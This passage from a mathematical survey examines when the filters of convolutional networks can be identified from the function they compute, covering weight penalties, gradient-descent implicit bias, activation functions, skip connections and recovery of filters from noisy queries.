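with equality exactly when every layer's gain has size |v̂[k]|^(1/L). The smallest penalty with which the network can produce v is

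(L/N) Σₖ |v̂[k]|^(2/L).

For example, the filters (1, 2) and (3, 1) have squared weights that add up to 15. Rescaling them until both have the same sum of squares lowers the total to 14.14. On a signal of length 4, the end-to-end gains have sizes 12, 7.07, 2 and 7.07, so the formula gives 14.07. One pair that reaches this minimum is

(2.55, 0.51, −0.11, 0.51) and (0.70, 2.54, 0.32, −0.10).

The penalty does not depend on phases, so applying all-pass kernels to one set of filters with minimum penalty gives infinitely many others. For a signal of even length N, each pair of adjacent layers still has N/2 − 1 free phases and two free signs. At length 32, this leaves 15 dimensions of freedom, compared with 32 without the penalty.

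The penalty also determines which layers block a frequency. If v̂[k] is zero, the penalty is smallest when every layer has zero gain at frequency k, so all-pass kernels can convert any minimum-penalty set of filters into any other.

### Why the cost favours few frequencies

With two layers, a large end-to-end gain needs relatively little weight in each layer because the layers' gains multiply. A gain of 16 adds 4² + 4² = 32 to the sum of squared weights, leaving out the factor 1/N. Sixteen gains of 4 have the same total energy, but each adds 2² + 2² = 8, for a total of 128.

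In a network with L layers, spreading a fixed energy equally over m frequencies, instead of putting it all in one, multiplies the penalty by m^(1 − 1/L). With one layer the factor is 1, so concentrated filters have no advantage. The factor is √m with two layers and approaches m as the number of layers grows, so in deep networks the penalty is close to the number of frequencies used.

### Several channels

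With several channels, the penalty is the sum of the squared sizes of all the gain matrices' entries. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty has the sum of σᵢ^(2/L) in place of |v̂[k]|^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of the end-to-end matrix V̂[k]. They reach this minimum with the singular value decomposition V̂[k] = U · S · T, where U and T preserve lengths and S is diagonal. Each layer gets a factor S^(1/L), and the last layer also gets U and the first T.

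The remaining freedom consists of unitary matrices, the complex matrices that preserve lengths. Inserting one and its inverse between two layers does not change any sum of squares.

For two layers, nothing else is left. At the minimum, Ŵ₂\*Ŵ₂ = Ŵ₁Ŵ₁\*, where the star means the conjugate transpose, because otherwise inserting some matrix close to the identity would lower the penalty. It follows that

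(Ŵ₁\*Ŵ₁)² = Ŵ₁\*Ŵ₂\*Ŵ₂Ŵ₁ = V̂\*V̂.

The outputs therefore determine Ŵ₁\*Ŵ₁, which fixes Ŵ₁ up to a unitary matrix on its left. Ŵ₁ then determines the second layer, because that layer must be zero on any direction the first layer never produces. This argument also works when V̂[k] has lower rank than the number of hidden channels, where invertible matrices did not account for all equivalent filters. For eight hidden channels, a signal of length 32 and full rank, 1,016 of the 2,048 dimensions of equivalent filters remain.

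### Short filters

For short filters at stride 1, the penalty settles the scales, up to sign, by making the sums of squares equal in all layers. It also separates most of the factorings, because the product of the filters' norms ‖wₗ‖ varies between them. For the end-to-end filter (1, −10, 35, −50, 24), with two layers of width 3:

| Filters, in either order | Sums of squares | Smallest penalty after rescaling |
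|---|---|---|
| (1, −3, 2) and (1, −7, 12) | 14 and 194 | 104.2 |
| (1, −4, 3) and (1, −6, 8) | 26 and 101 | 102.5 |
| (1, −5, 4) and (1, −5, 6) | 42 and 62 | 102.1 |

The penalty selects the last pair. If the network contains the first pair, an analyst who applies this rule will report the wrong filters, however precisely they have measured the outputs. Two analysts who apply the rule to the same end-to-end filter will agree (here, up to order and sign), but their agreement does not show that they have found another network's filters. That would require evidence that the other network's training followed the same rule and reached its minimum. For full-width filters, even this evidence would not determine the phases.

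*Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) studies filters of width K, from 1 to the full signal length N. Its networks have one convolutional layer, followed by an output layer with a weight for every position. When K = N, the two-layer formula above gives the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce v. When K = 1, the convolutional layer only rescales the signal and this minimum is 2‖v‖, which favours no frequency over another.

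For K = 2, scale the first filter so that its squared weights add up to 1. Its squared gain is then 1 + α cos(2πk/N) for some α between −1 and 1, and the output layer has to supply the rest. Choosing the best α gives the cost

2 · √( min over α of (1/N) Σₖ |v̂[k]|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/N)) ).

When α is positive, low frequencies carry a smaller penalty than high ones, and when α is negative the reverse is true. Neighbouring frequencies always have similar penalties, so a width-2 filter favours a broad band of frequencies, whereas a full-width filter favours a few isolated ones.

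Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that for single-channel inputs, the smallest penalty for a given end-to-end filter does not depend on the number of hidden channels. At this minimum, each channel's output-layer gains equal the conjugates of its first-layer gains times a factor common to all channels. The end-to-end filter therefore depends on the first-layer filters only through the sum of their power spectra. For any two filters of width K, a third filter of width K has a power spectrum equal to the sum of theirs, so it can replace both without changing the function or the penalty. We therefore can't infer the number of hidden filters from the penalty. For inputs with R channels, they prove this independence only for networks with at least RK hidden channels, and conjecture that R are enough.

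### Gradient descent without a penalty

In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that gradient descent can favour few frequencies even when the loss contains no penalty. They trained full-width linear networks to separate two classes with the exponential loss, exp(−y · f(x)), where f(x) is the output and the label y is 1 or −1. They assumed linearly separable data, meaning some linear function classifies every training example correctly. The exponential loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights never converge, and their theorem is about the direction in which the end-to-end filter grows.

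For two layers, counting the output layer, training selects the direction of the filter v with the smallest Σₖ |v̂[k]| among those with y · ⟨v, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example. For L > 2 layers, the sum becomes Σₖ |v̂[k]|^(2/L). The problem is then no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change allowed by the constraints lowers the sum to first order. Training a fully connected linear network with one output instead minimises ‖v‖ at every depth.

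The result holds for almost all separable datasets and starting weights when the steps are small enough. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the phases of v̂ converge.

The same paper shows that the layers' weights approach a stationary point of the sum of squared weights under the same constraints. Multiplying one layer's gain a by κ and dividing another layer's gain b by κ does not change the function. At κ = 1, the sum of squared weights changes with κ at a rate proportional to |a|² − |b|². This rate is zero at a stationary point, so |a| = |b|, as under the penalty.

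A later theorem by Lyu and Li (2020), restated by Jagadeesan and colleagues, weakens the assumptions. It covers any network in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, including networks with short filters and several channels. Once the network classifies all the training data correctly with a small enough loss, any limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the same kind. The theorem assumes training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

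These results don't automatically carry over to the squared loss, for which Gunasekar and colleagues call the bias "much more fragile". *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* reports regression and classification experiments in which fully connected and convolutional linear networks started from the same linear function but followed different paths.

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested their prediction about hidden channels on 128 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained two-layer networks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 hidden channels to tell 0 from 1 and compared the sums of squared weights. The theory didn't cover these networks, because they had biases and used the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Even so, with 3 × 3 filters, the median sum over five runs was between 4.945 and 4.948 for every number of channels. Filter size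 had a much larger effect, with medians of about 10.6 for 1 × 1 filters and 3.9 for 8 × 8 filters. On 512 colour images from CIFAR-10, linear networks with fewer than three hidden channels gave different sums, as the theory predicts for three input channels.

### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow keeps certain quantities at their starting values. For full-width layers, let q[k] be the DFT of the loss gradient with respect to the end-to-end filter, and let r̂ₗ[k] be the product of all the gains except layer l's. The chain rule gives

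dŵₗ[k]/dt = −q[k] · conjugate of r̂ₗ[k].

Multiplying both sides by the conjugate of ŵₗ[k] turns the right-hand side into −q[k] times the conjugate of v̂[k], which is the same for every layer. The real part of the left-hand side is then half the rate of change of |ŵₗ[k]|². At every frequency, the squared gains of all layers therefore change at the same rate, so |ŵᵢ[k]|² − |ŵⱼ[k]|² stays constant for every pair of layers.

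If we know the starting weights of a two-layer network, we know this difference, c = |ŵ₁[k]|² − |ŵ₂[k]|². Together with the product |v̂[k]|, it gives

|ŵ₁[k]|² = (c + √(c² + 4|v̂[k]|²)) / 2.

In the example (1, 2) and (3, 1), the gains at frequency 0 are 3 and 4, so c = −7 and |v̂[0]| = 12. The formula gives (−7 + 25)/2 = 9, so the first layer's gain is 3 or −3. The starting weights also determine the sign, because the second layer's squared gain is always at least 7, so its gain never reaches zero and keeps its original sign.

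The imaginary part of the same equation shows that |ŵₗ[k]|² times the rate at which the phase of ŵₗ[k] changes is also the same for all layers. If two layers start with gains of the same size, their phases change at the same rate, so the phase difference stays constant. The starting weights and v then determine both gains, up to reversing both signs. If the starting sizes differ, the final phases depend on the path training took.

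For short filters, Kohn and colleagues use the freedom to rescale layers to prove that ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖wⱼ‖² stays constant under gradient flow at stride 1. Suppose an investigator has recovered the filters (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5) up to rescaling, and knows that ‖w₁‖² − ‖w₂‖² started at −5. The recovered filters have squared norms 20 and 2.5, and rescaling preserves their product, 50, so the true ‖w₁‖² is (−5 + √(25 + 200))/2 = 5. Halving the first filter and doubling the second gives the true filters, (1, 2) and (3, 1), or both with their signs reversed. For L layers, Achour and colleagues prove that exactly 2^(L−1) rescalings match the known differences, and that they differ only in sign.

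However, the known differences do not determine the factoring, because the exchanged pair, (3, 1)/√2 and √2 · (1, 2), has the same end-to-end filter and the same difference, −5.

Real training conserves these quantities only approximately. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η changes the difference between two layers' squared norms by η² times the difference between their squared gradient norms. Under gradient flow with the squared-weight penalty, the difference decays as e^(−4λt), so the starting weights gradually lose their influence on the scales.

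### When the layers drop out of the dynamics

Under gradient flow, the end-to-end filter moves according to

dv/dt = −K · ∇ℓ(v), with K = J · Jᵀ,

where ℓ is the loss as a function of v, and J contains the derivatives of the end-to-end weights with respect to the layer weights. K, the neural tangent kernel, generally depends on the individual layers. If it depends only on v and the conserved differences, v follows the path of steepest descent for a Riemannian metric, which is a way of measuring lengths that varies from point to point.

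Achour and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds for linear convolutional networks in one dimension if every stride before the last layer exceeds one. It also holds in two or more dimensions, at any stride, if every filter is wider than one position in at least two directions. Both results apply to any starting weights but exclude certain exceptional end-to-end filters. The metric depends on the conserved differences. In fully connected linear networks, the same property generally requires a balanced start, in which Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ for neighbouring layers.

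One-dimensional networks with stride 1 generally lack this property. One example is the pair (1, 2) and (3, 1), compared with the exchanged pair that has the same difference of −5. If the loss gradient with respect to v is (1, 0, 0), the end-to-end filter starts moving along −(10, 5, 0) in the first network and along −(6.5, 5.5, 0) in the second. An observer could therefore distinguish the two pairs by watching further training, but not by querying the finished networks.

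### Testing the cost on trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the penalty predicts which frequencies trained networks respond to. They assumed the squared loss and images whose frequency components are uncorrelated, and compared the penalised gain with the gain that best fits the data without a penalty. Let τ be the variance of the training images at some frequency. With one layer, the penalty multiplies the gain by τ/(τ + λ). With two layers, it subtracts λ/τ from the gain's size, or sets the gain to zero if λ/τ exceeds that size. The penalty therefore reduces the gain most at frequencies that are weak in the training images. They predicted that a network's sensitivity would follow the frequency content of its training images, more closely with more layers or a stronger penalty.

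They measured sensitivity as the size of the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to each Fourier component of the input. They averaged it over validation images (5,000 for CIFAR-10) and over all frequencies of the same magnitude. For most settings they trained five networks from different random starts.

The training images came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The team also trained on versions of these images without the lowest frequencies, up to index 8 in each direction. This removed a quarter of the frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.5 per cent of those in an ImageNette image. The paper gives 0.13 per cent for ImageNette, which does not fit its filtering rule.

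| Networks | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width filters with ReLU, CIFAR-10 | Depth | Deeper networks matched the images more closely |
| Four-layer version of the same | Weight penalty | A stronger penalty gave a closer match |
| Myrtle, a small network with short filters, CIFAR-10 | Weight penalty | A stronger penalty gave a closer match |
| VGG, a standard image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Depth | Closer match on filtered images, unclear on ordinary ones |
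| ResNet, which has connections that skip layers, CIFAR-10 | Depth and weight penalty | No clear trend with depth, and a stronger penalty tilted sensitivity towards high frequencies |
| AlexNet, synthetic images | Frequency content of the images | Sensitivity rose with frequency, although the images had most power at low frequencies |

AlexNet's training objective, unlike the others, rewarded the network for spreading its outputs evenly over a sphere. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the network may have to amplify the weak high frequencies to do this.

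The results support the cost formula for plain classifiers but do not test how the gain is divided among layers. The derivative of the outputs with respect to the input depends only on the function the network computes, so equivalent filters give the same sensitivity to the input.

Contrary to the theory, even plain classifiers trained on the filtered images remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images did not contain. This is unsurprising in linear networks, where only the penalty acts on the gains at those frequencies and can shrink them slowly. But in most of the networks with activation functions, sensitivity to those frequencies was higher after training than at the random start, so slow shrinking cannot be the reason. Godfrey and colleagues consider activation functions, short filters and pooling (which merges neighbouring values) more likely causes.

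## What activation functions change

Practical networks apply an activation function σ to every hidden value before the next layer, so the output of two layers is w₂ ∗ σ(w₁ ∗ x). Because σ acts between the two filters, w₂ can undo very few changes to w₁.

### Passing a kernel through the activation

If the hidden signal is y = w₁ ∗ x, replacing w₁ with g ∗ w₁ changes the second layer's input from σ(y) to σ(g ∗ y). The second layer can compensate for this, whatever its original filter, only if some matrix B satisfies σ(Gy) = B · σ(y) for every y, where G is the matrix of convolution with g. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* to define the symmetries of a fully connected layer, and note that it often allows only permutations combined with scaling.

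A short calculation shows why. If one row of G has the entries aⱼ and the same row of B has the entries bⱼ, the condition for that row is

σ(Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ) = Σⱼ bⱼ · σ(yⱼ).

If we differentiate both sides with respect to one hidden value yⱼ and then another, yₘ, the right-hand side becomes zero because each of its terms contains only one hidden value. The left-hand side becomes aⱼ · aₘ · σ″(Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ). Unless the graph of σ is a straight line, aⱼ · aₘ must be zero for every such pair, so the row has at most one nonzero entry. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but its kink leads to the same conclusion, because the left-hand side has a kink wherever Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0, while the right-hand side can have one only where some yⱼ is zero.

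An invertible G can therefore only reorder and rescale positions, and the only circular convolutions that do this are scaled shifts.

The activation also restricts the scale λ, because multiplying its input by λ must multiply its output by a constant. The power tʳ allows every nonzero λ, ReLU allows every positive λ, and tanh allows only 1 and −1. For t + t², only λ = 1 works, because λt + λ²t² is a multiple of t + t² only if λ = λ².

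For squaring, the DFT gives the same answer. At frequency k, the DFT of the squared hidden signal is

(1/N) Σₘ ŷ[m] · ŷ[k − m],

so the frequencies no longer pass through the network separately. Inserting g multiplies each product by ĝ[m] · ĝ[k − m], but the second layer has only one gain at frequency k to compensate with. The factor ĝ[m] · ĝ[k − m] must therefore be the same for every m. If c[m] = ĝ[m]/ĝ[0], this means that c[m] · c[n] = c[m + n]. The only solutions are c[m] = e^(−2πimd/N) for a whole number d, which are the responses of shifts.

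The kernel g = (2, 1, 0, 0) fails this test. Its gains are (3, 2 − i, 1, 2 + i), so it multiplies the four products that make up frequency 0 by 9, 5, 1 and 5. In the linear case, this kernel turned the pair (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) into the equivalent pair (2, 3, 3, 1) and (3, −4, 2, −1)/5. With an activation between the layers, the two pairs give these outputs:

| Activation | Input | Original pair | New pair |
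|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, −1) | (3.4, 0.8, −0.4, −3.8) |
| ReLU | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0, −1) |
| ReLU | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.4, −0.2, −0.4, 0.2) |

With squaring, no other second filter would make the two networks match. The new hidden values are (2y[n] + y[n − 1])², which contain products of neighbouring values of y. The original network has no such products, and the second filter cannot cancel them because each appears in only one hidden value. With ReLU, the impulse does not distinguish the filter pairs because it makes every hidden value positive or zero, and ReLU leaves those values unchanged.

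The scaled shift (0, 2, 0, 0) passes through both activations. It turns the first filter into (0, 2, 2, 2) and the second into (−1, 0, 0, 1)/4 with squaring or (−1, 0, 0, 1)/2 with ReLU.

This argument rules out only changes that insert a kernel between two layers. Two different sets of filters might still give the same network for some other reason, so proving that the filters are unique requires a theorem about the whole network.

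### Power activations

Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks*, prove such a theorem for the activation tʳ, where r is a whole number greater than 1. Their networks can have any depth, widths and strides, but they have one channel, no padding, no biases and no activation after the last layer. If two sets of nonzero filters give the same function, each filter in one set is a multiple of the corresponding filter in the other, except that filters with zeros at their edges may also differ by a shift. In a two-layer network, if the first filter is multiplied by λ, the second must be divided by λʳ to keep the function the same.

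The smallest case shows how an activation separates the layers. With squaring and the filters (a, b) and (c, d), one output depends on three neighbouring inputs p, q and t:

c(ap + bq)² + d(aq + bt)² = a²c·p² + 2abc·pq + (b²c + a²d)·q² + 2abd·qt + b²d·t²

When the network squares its hidden values, the filters (a, b) = (1, 2) and (c, d) = (3, 1) give the output 3p² + 12pq + 13q² + 4qt + 4t². Dividing the coefficient of pq by twice that of p² gives b/a = 2, and dividing the coefficient of qt by that of pq gives d/c = 1/3. These ratios determine both filters up to scale. Swapping the filters, which has no effect without the squaring, now changes the output to 9p² + 6pq + 19q² + 12qt + 2t². With the same squaring, the six factorings of (1, −10, 35, −50, 24) into width-3 filters all give different functions.

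The general proof works backwards from the last layer:

1. One output is a weighted sum of powers, Σⱼ w_L[j] · hⱼʳ. Each hⱼ is the same polynomial applied to a different window of inputs.
2. The input at the edge of the combined window occurs in only one hⱼ, so every term that contains this input comes from a single r-th power.
3. Those terms determine the whole of hⱼ up to a constant. For example, (p + 2q)² = p² + 4pq + 4q², and the two terms containing p are enough to recover p + 2q up to sign. With r = 1 the only such term is p, which reveals nothing about q, so the argument fails for linear networks.
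4. Two networks with the same output therefore have the same hⱼ, up to a constant and possibly a shift. Comparing the remaining terms one window at a time matches the last layer's weights, and the same steps apply to the earlier layers.

The exceptions involve filters that would fit in a smaller network. With squaring, the filters (0, 1) and (1, 0) give q², as do (1, 0) and (0, 1). Anyone who overestimates the filter widths will face this ambiguity. If the true filters are (1, 2) and (3, 1) but each is allowed three weights, then (0, 1, 2) with (3, 1, 0) is equivalent to (1, 2, 0) with (0, 3, 1). Larger strides make such shifts rarer. With stride 2 in the first layer, moving the second filter by one position must be offset by moving the first by two, so the first filter needs two zeros at an edge.

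Shahverdi and colleagues also prove that, for nonzero filters, rescaling is the only small change that leaves the function the same to first order. Linear networks at stride 1 lack this property when layers share a root. If both filters are (1, 2), adding (ε, 0) to one and subtracting it from the other changes the end-to-end filter by only ε². An error of 0.01 in the weights could then go undetected if the measurement error is 0.0001. This problem matters because Kohn and colleagues expect training to produce repeated filters in linear networks.

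With some activations, even the scale of the filters can be identified. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) consider the same kind of network with a generic polynomial activation that satisfies σ(0) = 0 and has a high enough degree for the network's depth. Generic filters can then be recovered uniquely from the function they give. If a nonzero function comes from more than one set of filters, there are only finitely many such sets, and the ambiguity again arises from movable zeros at the edges.

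The paper suggests extending its results to other activations by polynomial approximation but leaves a rigorous proof to future work. A polynomial close to ReLU can make the filters' scale unique in theory, but filters rescaled by positive factors would still give almost the same outputs on the range where the approximation is good.

### Why circular networks keep their shifts

Hendi, Persson and Larfors (2026), in *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a similar theorem for full-width filters. Their theorem covers any finite group, which is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the N shifts of a circular signal. A group convolution has one weight for each move, so for circular shifts it is ordinary circular convolution.

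In single-channel networks with no biases and the activation tʳ, where r ≥ 2, generic filters are identifiable up to rescaling and group moves. If such a network has L layers and acts on circular signals of length N, each of the L − 1 hidden signals can shift separately, which gives Nᴸ⁻¹ combinations of shifts. Two layers on a signal of length 32 therefore have one free scale and 32 possible shifts, compared with 32 dimensions of freedom without an activation.

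The proof completes the argument about passing kernels through the activation. If two networks agree, convolving both outputs with the inverse of the second network's last filter leaves an r-th power from the second network equal to a weighted sum of r-th powers from the first. Hendi and colleagues show that for generic filters, such a sum can be an r-th power only if it has a single term. The two last filters therefore differ by a scaled shift, and the same argument applies to the earlier layers. They also confirmed the result by computer algebra for the squaring activation and groups with up to six elements.

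Shifts remain possible with circular convolution because a weight that leaves one end of a full-width filter returns at the other. An unpadded layer has a fixed window, so a shift loses any nonzero weight it moves past the edge. The theorem for unpadded networks therefore allows shifts only for filters with zeros at their edges.

The theorem for generic full-width filters may not apply to short filters on a circular signal, because short filters form a set of measure zero among full-width filters. The theorem for unpadded networks does apply if the window of inputs that determines each output fits inside the signal. Each output is then the same function of its inputs as in an unpadded network, and the proof uses only one output. The same reasoning covers zero padding if at least one output depends on no padded values.

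### ReLU networks

In a network with one channel, one hidden layer, no padding and no biases, the kinks of ReLU are enough to recover the filters if neither filter has zeros at its edges. The output Σⱼ w₂[j] · ReLU((w₁ ∗ x)[i − j]) has a kink wherever a hidden value with nonzero weight crosses zero. These kinks lie on planes perpendicular to shifted copies of w₁, so they determine w₁ up to a nonzero factor. The change of slope across each plane then gives the corresponding weight of w₂.

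Only the sign of w₁ remains to be determined. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, reversing the sign would change the output by w₂ ∗ w₁ ∗ x, which is nonzero for some inputs. The filters are therefore identifiable up to positive scaling.

With several hidden channels, reordering the first layer's filters and biases, and the second layer's input channels to match, also leaves the network's output unchanged. The argument about passing kernels through the activation shows that an inserted matrix can otherwise only multiply each channel by a positive number (and shift it, if the filters have full width on a circle). For eight hidden channels on a signal of length 32, the 2,048 dimensions of the linear case shrink to eight, one scale per channel, and the channels can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

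Special filters can still have hidden alternatives. Take one input channel, two hidden channels and one output channel:

(3, 1) ∗ ReLU((1, 2) ∗ x) − (1, 2) ∗ ReLU((3, 1) ∗ x)

Reversing the signs of both first-layer filters does not change this function. The reversal adds a linear term for each channel, but the two terms are (3, 1) ∗ (1, 2) ∗ x and its negative, so they cancel. If the weights are drawn at random, the probability of this cancellation is zero.

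Deeper networks are harder to analyze. For fully connected ReLU networks with biases, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that some open set of weights is identifiable up to reordering units and positive scaling, provided that the input and every hidden layer have at least two units. The proof uses the kinks in the network's function, which occur where units switch on or off. A first-layer unit switches along a flat surface, whereas a later unit's surface bends where it crosses an earlier unit's. These bends reveal the order of the units, which can't be recovered this way in a linear network because it has no kinks.

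An open set need not contain almost all weights. The same paper constructs another open set in which the weights have infinitely many alternatives even though no unit is superfluous.

Convolutional networks raise a further difficulty. When they are written as fully connected networks, many of their weights are equal and, with short filters, most are zero. They therefore form a set of measure zero among fully connected networks, and an open set of those networks can contain none of them.

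Short filters also violate the paper's definition of generic weights, which requires products of neighbouring weight matrices to keep the highest possible rank whichever units are switched off. If only one unit is left on in each of two neighbouring hidden layers, the product is proportional to the weight that connects them, so it is zero when that weight is zero. A filter between two hidden layers always produces such zero weights when it is shorter than the signal.

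The filters can still be unambiguous when a network violates the definition, because the theorem compares the network with every fully connected network of the same size, and someone who knows the network is convolutional has far fewer alternatives to rule out. But convolutional networks need their own proof. Hendi and colleagues make the same point about polynomial activations, where shared weights break the assumptions of the theorems for fully connected networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* calls the identifiability of ReLU networks a well-known open problem, and none of these theorems solves it for convolutional networks with several hidden layers.

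### Skip connections

*Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) studies networks in which every layer adds its input to its output. A layer with input f, weight matrix W and bias b computes σ(Wf + b) + f, and the added f is called a skip connection. Rescaling or reordering the hidden values would also change the copy of f that the skip connection carries to the output, and no later layer could undo that change.

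All layers in these networks have the same width. If the activation function σ is a polynomial of degree at least five with generic coefficients, the network uniquely determines generic weights and biases, including the order of the units. For the power tʳ with r ≥ 3, the weights are unique if r is odd. If r is even, reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias together leaves the network unchanged. The known theorems for fully connected networks without skip connections require a degree that grows with the square of the width.

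The proof compares the degrees of polynomial terms. The last activation raises a polynomial to the r-th power, which gives terms of much higher degree than the skip connection can. These terms determine the last layer's input to σ, up to sign when r is even. The same comparison then recovers the earlier layers.

These results also extend to convolutional networks, including those with several channels. The main theorem applies to all weights that satisfy two explicit conditions, each of which fails only where certain polynomials in the weights all vanish. Dahlgren and colleagues show that both conditions hold when every weight matrix is the identity and the biases are zero. The identity matrix is a convolution with the impulse as its filter. Generic convolutional filters therefore satisfy both conditions, with circular boundaries or zero padding that preserves the signal's length, as long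 as the filter's window includes the impulse. For even powers, sign reversals must apply to a whole channel at once, or the layer would stop being a convolution.

The theorem requires a skip connection around every layer. Many residual networks skip two or more layers at a time, and the hidden channels inside each block can still be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled. The theorem also requires a nonlinear activation. In a linear network, a skip connection only adds the impulse to each filter, so the resulting filters have all the ambiguities of ordinary linear filters.

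### Units that never switch

ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If a unit's pre-activation is positive for every input, ReLU has no effect on that unit and the ambiguities of the linear case still apply.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, determine exactly when this and related problems occur in fully connected networks with two hidden layers. They assume generic weights and a first hidden layer with at least two units but no more units than the network has inputs. The weights fail to be identifiable exactly when the second layer's weights and biases show one of these sign patterns:

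- A unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- A unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
- Every second-layer unit has a positive weight on the same first-layer unit, while all other weights and the biases are negative.

In the third case, part of a bias can move from one layer to the next. For example, ReLU(ReLU(t + 2) − 3) and ReLU(ReLU(t + 1) − 2) both equal ReLU(t − 1).

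These patterns have positive probability, so generic weights are not always identifiable. For two hidden layers of two units each, Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive bounds of 37.5 and 76.6 per cent on the share of all weights that are identifiable. For eight units each, the bounds are 96.9 and 98.4 per cent.

The ReLU after a convolutional layer can easily have no effect. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if the next filter has only positive weights and no bias, as in a blur, its outputs are never negative either. Suppose that h = ReLU(w₁ ∗ x) passes through the filter (1, 2), another ReLU and the filter (3, 1). The result is (3, 7, 2) ∗ h, and swapping the two filters gives the same result. If the filters are positive and full-width, every invertible kernel close enough to the impulse again gives an equivalent pair, because it keeps the weights positive.

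This example also shows why checking neighbouring layers in pairs is not enough. Let the three filters be (1, −1), (1, 2) and (3, 1), each followed by ReLU. Taken alone, the first two layers determine their filters up to positive scaling. The last two also do so if their input y can take either sign, because the values of (1, 2) ∗ y then cross zero. In the full network, however, the second layer receives only non-negative values, so the last two filters can be swapped without changing the output. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that pairwise checks can also fail for fully connected ReLU networks. They contrast this with polynomial networks, for which Usevich and colleagues established identifiability by examining pairs of layers.

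The data can also keep ReLU units from switching between on and off. The ReLU networks with first filters (1, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 3, 1) gave the same output for the impulse. Both filters have only non-negative weights, so every non-negative input gives non-negative hidden values, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two networks therefore agree on all images stored as raw brightness values, although their filters differ by more than a scaled shift. Subtracting the average brightness first produces inputs of both signs, for which the networks' outputs can differ.

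More generally, a ReLU network is linear (apart from a constant) on any set of inputs that switch the same units on and off. The outputs for such inputs determine only the product of the layers' matrices, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off. If some units are always on and others switch, the ambiguity affects only the units that are always on. In a fully connected layer that takes more than three non-negative inputs and feeds more than three outputs, three units that are always on leave nine dimensions of freedom besides rescaling.

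Power activations avoid this problem in exact arithmetic, because a polynomial's values on any small ball of inputs determine it everywhere. Other smooth activations can nearly reproduce the problem. For example, tanh t differs from t by only 0.3 per cent at t = 0.1, so if the hidden values stay that small, slight measurement noise can hide the difference between filters that are equivalent in the linear network.

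## Recovering filters from queries and checking the result

Someone who can query a network but cannot read its weights has to infer the filters from the outputs. The method is short for linear networks, but it is hard to know enough about the network beforehand and to control the effect of measurement errors.

### Steps for a linear network

Take a linear network with one channel.

1. **Measure the end-to-end filter.** If the network has biases, first subtract its output for the zero input from every other output. An impulse then returns the filter directly, and an impulse of height 100 reduces the effect of output noise a hundredfold. With a varied set of inputs and circular boundaries, the least-squares estimate of the gain at frequency k is the sum of ŷ[k] times the conjugate of x̂[k], divided by the sum of |x̂[k]|², with both sums over the inputs. This step assumes that the network is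 linear, treats all positions alike and receives signals at least as long as the end-to-end filter. The investigator can test the first two assumptions by adding inputs together and by shifting them.
2. **Check the frequency coverage.** The divisor in that estimate is the total input power at frequency k. With equal noise at all frequencies, the variance of the estimated gain is inversely proportional to this power, and at a frequency with no power the gain stays unknown. If the investigator knows that the end-to-end filter is short, it is better to fit its weights directly, because a few frequencies can then be enough.
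3. **Factor the filter's polynomial.** This requires only the measured filter, but its accuracy matters a great deal.
4. **List the factorings that the architecture allows.** This step requires the number of layers, their widths and their strides.
5. **Fix the scale.** The outputs contain no information about it. Knowledge of the training can help, since a penalty on squared weights makes the layers' norms equal and gradient flow conserves the differences between their squared norms. Otherwise the investigator has to choose a convention, such as norm 1 for every layer except the last, and should report it as a convention.

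Step 4 is much less useful when the architecture is unknown. The end-to-end filter (1, −10, 35, −50, 24) has six factorings into two filters of width 3. If the investigator knows only that all strides are 1, there are eight possible lists of layer widths, ranging from one layer of width 5 to four layers of width 2. Together they allow 75 factorings. These counts leave out layers of width 1, which only rescale the signal.

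### How noise affects the factors

Suppose both layers have the filter (1, −1), so the end-to-end filter is (1, −2, 1), whose polynomial has a double root at 1. If the measured last entry is too low by 0.0001, the polynomial becomes (x − 1)² − 0.0001. Its roots are 0.99 and 1.01, so the recovered filters are (1, −0.99) and (1, −1.01). The second weight in each filter is off by 0.01, a hundred times the measurement error. The weight error grows with the square root of the measurement error, so reducing the weight error to 0.001 would require measuring the entry to within 0.000001.

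If the entry is too high by 0.0001 instead, the roots are 1 ± 0.01i, and no two real filters of width 2 give the measured result exactly, even though the convolution of the true filters differs from it by only 0.0001. Requiring an exact factoring would therefore rule out the correct architecture. It is safer to look for real filters of the right widths whose convolution is close to the measurement, and to compare the remaining error with the noise.

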